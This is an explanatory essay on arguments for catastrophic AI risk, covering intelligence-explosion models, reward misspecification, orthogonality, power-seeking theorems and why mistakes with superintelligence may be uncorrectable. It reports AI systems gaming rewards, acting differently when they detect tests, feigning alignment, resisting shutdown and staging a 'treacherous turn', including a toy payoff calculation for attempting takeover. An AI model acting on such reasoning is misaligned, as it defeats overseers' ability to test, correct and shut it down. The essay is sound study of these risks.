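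When the simulated tests took 100 times longer, as they might in a laboratory, even a perfect chooser took about 95 times longer to finish. The simulation leaves out ways of making tests faster, so it probably overstates the delay. The simulation applies least to software, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

Some parts of AI research may also be hard to automate. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the whole process to ten times its old speed. An explosion requires that share to keep shrinking, though not to disappear. Tadepalli models this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. The standard model merges the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's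 first GPT models.

An explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. To measure capability, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion.

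Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The more useful results are that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs, and that uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than all other uncertainties combined.

The model probably makes automation look too easy. It treats the length of a task as the only thing that makes it hard for AI, but AI also struggles with some short tasks that require judgement. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

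Automating only part of the work could still cause a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at half its maximum speed. AI might quickly double that speed, but could then gain nothing more by improving how the code uses the chip. Someone measuring progress during the spurt might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### How long each round takes

If training each new generation of AI takes months, progress can't be arbitrarily fast, however good the researchers are. Forethought replies that developers can improve an existing model through post-training, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could give a model ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Training runs could keep getting shorter, though nobody has shown how short they can get.

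Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this delay is central to the mathematics. The standard equation treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement instantly helped produce the next. In the example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into about 19 months, at which point software quality would be infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1. Ord objects that even as mathematics, the equation produces this result too easily, because it ignores the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes.

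He illustrates the role of generation time with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

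Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory or training run can't go any faster. The two versions match for almost four years and then diverge completely.

| Months since the start | Speed with no minimum time | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 36 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 42 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 45 | 16 times | 16 times |
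| 48 | infinite | 32 times |
| 60 | – | 512 times |

With the minimum generation time, speed eventually grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but never infinite. Larger gains in each round would not change this, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. For speed to become infinite, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1 month, ½ month, ⅓ month, ¼ month and so on shrink too slowly, since their total length grows without limit.

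Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of AI improving AI. An agent can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, and the gains soon run out. Better pre-training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to pass through several phases. Progress first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work and shortens each round, the growth rate itself rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally levels off.

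The plateau could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might determine its level, so two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. With the figures from Chan and colleagues, this exponent and the ratio λ/β both come to 1.39, but only by coincidence. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, the exponent would be 1.5 and the ratio would be 2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but they are different measures of how strongly it does.

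Ord also shows that we can't tell from a rising growth rate where a process will end. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, the standard equation would suggest a curve heading for infinity, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching it.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a strong version of the idea, in which AI keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence because fast growth usually stops. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the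 population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

One of his main arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued only because companies hugely increased their spending.

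The growth model already includes falling research productivity, as β. Falling productivity stops an explosion only if it outpaces the growth of the workforce. Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times. Even if that is several times too high, returns in the chip industry were well above 1 while its research productivity was collapsing. But the estimate counts spending on equipment as well as labour, so it doesn't show that labour alone would have kept returns above 1.

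Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt a rapid explosion in hardware, but weaker reasons to doubt one that uses existing chips. Thorstad suggests that software may be near its limits too, since people have worked on neural networks and search algorithms for a long time. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that software efficiency still improves severalfold every year. Forethought adds that there is no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, because people are probably only the first animals clever enough to do science.

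His last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while using exponentially more computing power. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither the ratings nor the odds measure how much research an AI could do.

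Thorstad is more persuasive about what evidence the case for an explosion needs. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small gains in intelligence can produce large gains in the ability to design machines, citing the gap between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person. Thorstad answers that one moment early in the history of computing can't show whether such returns would last. The same objection applies to estimates of r, which cover a few years of human research and can't show that r would stay above 1 while software improved a thousandfold.

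Some defenders make a weaker claim than unlimited growth. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical criticisms, defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Thorstad's arguments make unlimited growth very unlikely, but they are much weaker against a year or two of progress at ten times today's pace. Existing estimates of r and of the need for experiments are too uncertain to show whether such a period will happen.

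### Why speed matters even without an explosion

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double just after full automation. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle, yet software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. Forethought compares this to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today from all sources, including more chips, but it would begin with AI that could already do all the work of AI researchers.

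Ord makes a similar point about a one-time tenfold speedup, which would bring a decade of AI progress at the old pace every year. A three-month safety review would span two and a half years' worth of progress, and a company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equivalent to five years. If companies released models as often as they do now, each model would be a much larger step up from the last, and people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before facing much stronger ones.

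AI could speed up some protective work too. Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in computer security to benefit from the same tools, although organisations may be slow to install the fixes. They are more worried about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Laws and international agreements also take time to negotiate, even if AI drafts them well.

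Faster progress would probably also mean that people do less of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that people could then lose both the chance to notice faults in new systems and the expertise to fix them. The AI systems doing the research would also be building their own successors, so a fault in one generation could pass to the next before anybody found it.

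## Why might a superintelligent system pursue goals that people did not intend?

The faults that one generation of AI could pass on to the next include unintended goals. These can arise because developers shape a neural network through rewards and can't write a goal directly into it. The argument's second premise is that a superintelligent system may end up with such goals, and the third is that most of them would give the system reason to gain power and resist correction. Researchers have tested the second premise in experiments, though only on much weaker systems, while the case for the third rests mostly on theory.

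### How training goes wrong

Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing, a failure called reward misspecification. They measure something that usually goes with the result they want, and the system finds a way to score well without producing that result. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2016 case in which OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and its designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets as they reappeared.

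In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so every key was useful, and an agent whose goal was to collect keys behaved just like one whose goal was to open chests. When the researchers moved the agent to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

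The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI could have fixed the boat by rewarding it for finishing the race. The reward for the keys was already correct, so the researchers would have had to vary the training instead, for instance by including levels with more keys than chests. This is easy in a small game but much harder for a superintelligent system, because some of the situations that matter most, such as a real chance to escape human control, are too dangerous to include in training.

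Both of these agents were simple, but similar problems occur in the most advanced systems. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain reward. They add that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

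These failures make it likely that a superintelligent system would have some unintended goals, but not that those goals would be disastrous. As Thorstad points out, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but threaten nobody. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about people losing control of their future, or that wants something else so strongly that it would accept that loss.

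### Would a superintelligence see that its goal was wrong?

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that people cannot count on a very intelligent system to notice that its goal is pointless or cruel and drop it. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. An agent can use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

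The thesis is only that such combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if it made hostile AI likely. Bostrom also claimed that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. He wrote this before developers began training large models on human writing, and that training may have changed which goals are easy to produce.

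Some philosophers doubt even the modest claim. People who are good at other kinds of reasoning tend to be good at moral reasoning too, so a superintelligence might be better at it than any human. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If Railton is right, developers could not easily build a system with high general intelligence but no moral sensitivity.

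Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral knowledge. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might write excellent ethics papers and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do. But it would have no motive to give up making paperclips, because doing so would work against the only goal it has.

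A more ambitious version of the objection tries to supply the motive by combining three philosophical claims: that there are objective moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent being could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the last claim moral internalism. Together, these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what was right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

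Dung grants all three claims and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not predict how knowledge will affect a mind. A professor of ethics might give impeccable moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely makes moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence stated that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not really judged killing to be wrong, but the system would be just as dangerous.

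This answers the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it is a weaker answer to Railton, whose claim is about what learning usually produces. Dung concedes that nobody knows whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems no matter which reward they chose. If they couldn't, a system's general ability would put some limits on its goals.

Dung's reply also assumes that an agent has reason to keep its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. But the agent has to decide while it still has the old goal, and if it compares the likely results then, keeping the goal will usually look better.

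### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the logic of the argument. They reduce it to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises but think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. In their view, a system would need general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has.

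Müller and Cannon also think the argument would fail if it used one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an agent with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A system with purely instrumental intelligence may be no threat. Go programs already play at a superhuman level, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

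The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal and consider switching to preserving ecosystems. But it would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips that would result, so it should nearly always keep its current goal.

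Häggström describes an exceptional case in which a paperclip maximiser should rewrite its own goal. A more powerful AI captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing produces the most paperclips, so the maximiser can reflect on its goal and revise it, but the revision still serves the original goal. Häggström suspects that people revise their goals more freely because they don't know clearly what those goals are. He leaves open whether objective moral truths would change this conclusion.

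Häggström's argument is logically stronger. A system's skill at planning, science and persuasion would make it hard to control, and those skills don't obviously require good goals. But Müller and Cannon expose the assumption that the system judges everything by one fixed final goal. People don't seem to judge things this way, and nobody knows whether a very capable neural network would.

### Why different goals might favour the same means

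The third premise goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted by Bostrom). Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that interfered with almost everything else they wanted. Besides survival, stable goals and resources, Bostrom's list of things useful for a wide range of final goals includes greater intelligence, which leads to better decisions, and better technology, which lets an agent do more with the same materials and energy.

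Critics point out that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, where stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

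Bostrom answers that even a very limited goal can lead to unlimited acquisition if the agent gives up nothing by acquiring more. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. The milk example differs because delay counts against the goal. So the thesis is most convincing for open-ended goals and for agents so capable that they give up very little to gain resources.

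### What mathematicians have proved

A small example shows how an agent could have reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. Suppose it can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Since we know nothing about its goals, we draw the value it places on each outcome independently from the same distribution, say uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the most valuable, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on allowed a choice among 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times in a hundred.

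Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result, which they published in its final form in 2021. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that brings the greatest total of discounted rewards. They define the power of a state as follows:

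power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward starting from the state − reward in the state itself)

The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out the reward in the current state because power concerns the future, and the factor in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. In the small example, if the agent can stay forever in the outcome it chooses, being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of a single number drawn between 0 and 1. Being on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

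In their theorem, Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by rearranging the rewards. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1. These values can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. The theorem applies to any environment where two actions lead to separate regions and the futures available in one region include a copy of those in the other, apart from the names of the states. The action that leads to the larger region is then best under at least as many rearrangements as the other action. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so it offers the fewest futures.

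*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, stresses that this tendency comes from symmetries in the environment and does not depend on giving machines human motives. But the theorem covers only keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### How the goals are drawn

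Gallow investigated the same question with decision theory and reached a more modest conclusion. He too draws an agent's desires at random, giving each way the world might turn out an independent value with the same average. He finds that for any two particular acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In the small example, the agent prefers staying on to shutdown three times in four because it can choose among the three outcomes later. If it instead got one of them at random, it would prefer staying on only half the time.

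Gallow finds three tendencies in agents with random desires. They tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, keeping their present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that commits it to A. Two of the three possible results require it to keep its desires, so if the values of the results are independent, keeping its desires is best two times in three. This supports the assumption behind Dung's reply. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

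An agent can want more choices without wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play at least once, because most possible plans begin with a round of roulette.

The result about pairs of acts is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an agent has 100 plans and is as likely to prefer any one as any other. If 90 of them begin with gathering resources, the agent will probably begin that way. Whether real decisions look like this depends on the situation. In a discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in one such decision.

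These results all depend on how the modeller chooses the goals and divides up the outcomes. Thorstad shows this with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One response, Thorstad says, is that agents really would go there, in which case people could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. The other is that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep in ten different ways and being off, in which case the number of states in a model is weak evidence of how real agents behave.

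Small changes to the four-outcome example have a large effect on the answer.

| Assumption | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Four independent values, and the agent can choose among three outcomes if it stays on | 75% |
| The same, but chance decides which of the three outcomes it gets | 50% |
| The agent cares only about whether it is on or off | 50% |
| Shutdown is a Dreamland of ten states, each with its own value | 23% |
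| Training makes shutdown the most valued outcome in nine systems out of ten | 10% |

Gallow draws a superintelligence's desires from a probability distribution, and he has asked critics who reject his approach to say which distribution they would use instead. The request is fair because the claim that a superintelligence is "likely" to seek power has no clear meaning without a distribution.

### Trained systems are not random draws

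The last row of the table points to Thorstad's main objection, which is that developers don't choose a system's goals at random. He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. We could swap the values he places on the two acts and get a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become one. Adding other crimes, such as blackmail and murder, increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He argues that a superintelligence that had learned even imperfectly from reasonably good training could likewise have reliable values.

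One reply is to consider only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, as Krakovna and Kramar did in a 2023 paper described in *The Veto Variable (2026)*. They argued that an agent with such a goal is "likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation". This is another example of goal misgeneralisation. Like the agent that collected keys, a system could do everything right in training and still have learned a goal that leads it to act differently in new circumstances.

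The reply is an improvement, but it still depends on an assumption about which of the compatible goals training would produce. Training might strongly favour the intended goal. Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise their reward, which makes it risky to apply theorems about optimal agents to such systems.

Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking control from humanity. In Turner's theorem, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense. Thorstad observes that people often want money and influence, but few would rob a bank to get them, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. This is partly because they fear failure, but most people also care about others and about fairness, and would find world domination unappealing.

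Bostrom would answer that a system with no such concerns has no reason to hold back, and that people could be both a potential threat to it and a source of matter it could use. So the third premise depends heavily on the second. It is hard to think of an open-ended goal that an agent could pursue better after being switched off. But whether the agent would harm people to stay on depends on how much it cares about them compared with everything else it wants.

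### The case for ordinary training

The best reason for optimism is that developers no longer have to express what they want as a formula. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his scenario, the system gives everyone on Earth tumours within weeks, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad tried the scenario on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

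A model learns a lot about what people value from the enormous amount of human writing used in pre-training, including limits that people rarely state. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this makes language models much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Post-training can then build on the model's existing understanding of human values. Some developers also write out principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and train their models to follow them.

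Broad training should also reduce misgeneralisation. The agent that collected keys had seen only one small game, so it had no way to tell that keys were only a means of opening chests. A language model learns from text on almost every subject and can easily explain why collecting keys without opening chests would be a mistake. Thorstad argues that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. The model's values would not have to be perfect, as long as it cared enough about people not to take away their control.

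The obvious difficulty is Dung's distinction between knowing what is moral and being motivated to do it. GPT-4o recognised and rejected a monstrous plan when asked, but its answer doesn't show how a far more capable agent would act in the middle of a long task if breaking a rule would help and nobody had asked about it. The 2026 incidents that Rendall and colleagues cite are a warning, because the systems involved apparently broke rules they understood.

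Post-training can also pull a model away from what it learned from human writing. Dung notes that developers can train even large and sophisticated models to maximise a simple reward, such as the score in a video game. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. This training rewards a program for passing its tests, even if it passes by cheating, unless the developers check for that. If this kind of training keeps growing, the values in human writing may influence the finished system's behaviour less.

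The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more pessimistic, and thinks a superintelligent system would very likely be goal-oriented and pursue the wrong goals. The main argument for this view is that different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A system would behave well in training if it shared its developers' values, but also if it wanted something else and understood that good behaviour would earn reward. Rendall and colleagues make the same point, citing among others a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If this argument is right, human writing and explicit principles offer less protection than they seem to, because they teach a system what its developers want to see, which would help it behave well in training whatever its own goals were.

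This is a strong reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of good goals, but a weaker reason to think that bad goals are very likely. Many more unwanted goals than wanted ones may fit the same behaviour, but Thorstad's objection to counting applies here too, since training doesn't select goals at random. To justify "very likely", MIRI needs evidence that training tends to favour unwanted goals. The optimists also need evidence that training makes a system act on its understanding of human values and not merely on what earns reward. The most useful tests would give capable models a chance to gain something by breaking their principles when nothing suggested that they were being watched.

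## Why might mistakes with a superintelligent system be impossible to correct?

The argument's fourth premise is that people could not find and fix unintended goals in a superintelligent system reliably or in time. If they could, as they can with faults in most software, such goals would be a manageable problem. The table compares present systems with a superintelligent one as the premise describes it.

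| | Present systems | A superintelligent system, if the premise is right |
|---|---|---|
| Can people judge its output? | Mostly, though long or specialised work often requires help from other AI | Often not |
| Do tests predict its behaviour in use? | Partly, but leading models can often recognise a test | Not in the most dangerous situations, which nobody can test safely |
| How fast does it act? | It writes text and code much faster than people, who still direct most of the important work | It could finish a plan before anyone had reviewed the first step |
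| Is it easy to copy? | Yes, for anyone who has its weights | Yes, and it could make the copies itself |
| Can people undo a failure? | They can usually retrain or withdraw the model, though some harm is permanent | Perhaps not, if it resists or has spread to other computers |

Speed and copying are differences of degree. MIRI points out that current models already produce prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any person. The claim that mistakes could be impossible to correct depends more on whether people can judge the system's work, test it and recover from its failures.

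### Work that people do not understand

To correct a model, developers need to be able to tell good output from bad. If a reviewer can read a record of what the model did and see that it cheated, the developers can retrain it and check again. But if the work is too complex for the reviewer to follow, the developers may reward a subtle fault without knowing it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought in November 2025 that AI had not yet reached this point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that some records had become so long that reviewers wanted AI's help, but people could still understand what the models were doing. Chan and colleagues reported in September 2026 that recent systems had become harder to oversee, and they consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

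Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, even outside mathematics and software. A patient can tell that a treatment worked without knowing any biochemistry. But many important decisions have no such check. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose AI adviser keeps giving good advice. The executive sees that the advice works but not why, and the job slowly shrinks to approving whatever the system proposes. The good results are evidence, but only about effects the executive can see. They would not reveal a plan whose harms appear ten years later, or a growing dependence that makes it impractical to switch the system off.

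Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, may offer another way to check. Hubinger expects models to become harder to judge by their behaviour, but sees no fundamental reason why their internal workings must become harder to read. A more capable model can fake good behaviour more convincingly during a test, but it may be no better at hiding the pretence in its internal processing. If so, a large gap in ability would matter less. People would still have to understand what they found, though, and a much more capable system might use concepts they lack.

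### The treacherous turn

In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines decades in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a promising general AI in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, and releases it. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak and begins to pursue its own goals openly once it is strong enough.

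A system could switch from cooperating to attempting a takeover without any change in its goals. Suppose it values cooperating at 10, a successful takeover at 100, and a failed attempt at 0 because people would retrain it. It does better to cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 10 percent, and to attempt a takeover once the chance is higher than that.

This example also suggests that people might get a warning, because a system that acted on a 15 percent chance would usually fail. A patient system would wait for better odds. But *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that a system might make an early attempt if it expected more powerful AI later, since its chances might never improve.

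Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that doesn't begin with deceit. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by answering questions well, being pleasant and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal better. A test run before the AI had that idea couldn't have found a hidden plan, because there wasn't one yet.

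Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first test him as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they held power.

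Researchers can test an AI by trying to convince it that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that falls for a fake opportunity differs from one that can recognise a real one. This is a good reason not to rely on a passed test, although a failed one still reveals a problem that developers can study. Hubinger says that the misaligned behaviour found by late 2025 was easy to detect, partly because models wrote out their bad reasoning openly, but he expects more capable models to hide it better.

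### Only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their central argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so developers can experiment and survive their mistakes. "After" begins when AI could do these things if it chose to. Developers must test their methods Before, but if the methods fail After, nobody gets to try again. Adler's review of the book gives the example of a system that spreads across the internet like a virus, so nobody can unplug it.

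Yudkowsky defends the argument at greater length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using examples from space flight. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could repair its software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive an update to fix the mistake. A fault that led an AI to resist retraining would likewise disable the means of correcting that fault.

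Yudkowsky's other example is the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months in space, which tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. NASA's engineers understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network.

But having only one chance isn't always alarming. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out that you also can't retry the first sip from a new bottle of water if it contains deadly poison, but this doesn't worry us because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising under similar enough conditions. So Yudkowsky and Soares also need to argue that failure is reasonably likely and that safe experiments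 can't teach developers enough to prevent it.

Carlsmith also thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever strong enough to take over. This would probably mean using some AI systems to restrain others, which works only if they don't all fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such a scheme would itself have to work the first time.

### Ten generations of risk

Surviving one dangerous generation of AI would not end the risk, because the next might fail in a new way. Suppose that each of ten generations, considered separately, has a 5 percent chance of an unrecoverable failure. If the chances are independent, the probability of surviving all ten is

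0.95^10 = 0.60

A 5 percent risk taken ten times becomes a risk of about 40 percent if each risk is independent of the others. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and independence is a strong assumption. It implies that success with one generation of systems is no evidence about the next, even though developers reuse designs, data and training methods. Other assumptions give very different results.

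| Assumption | Chance of surviving all ten generations |
|---|---|
| Each generation has an independent 5% risk | 60% |
| The shared training method is equally likely to be sound (no risk) or flawed (a 10% risk each time) | 67% |
| There is a 5% chance of one shared fault, which would ruin the first generation | 95% |
| The risk starts at 5% and halves each time, as people learn | 90% |
| The risk starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each time | 37% |

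A shared cause improves the odds because each success is evidence that the method is sound. That evidence is weaker if later systems can do things earlier ones could not. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the risk to rise as systems become more powerful, while people who think developers will learn quickly would expect it to fall.

Adding safeguards helps less when they tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose three AI monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only once in a thousand, but if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all three miss it one time in ten. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could fail together without any agreement, for instance if a war gave many of them an opportunity to seize power at the same time.

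### Would a system let people switch it off?

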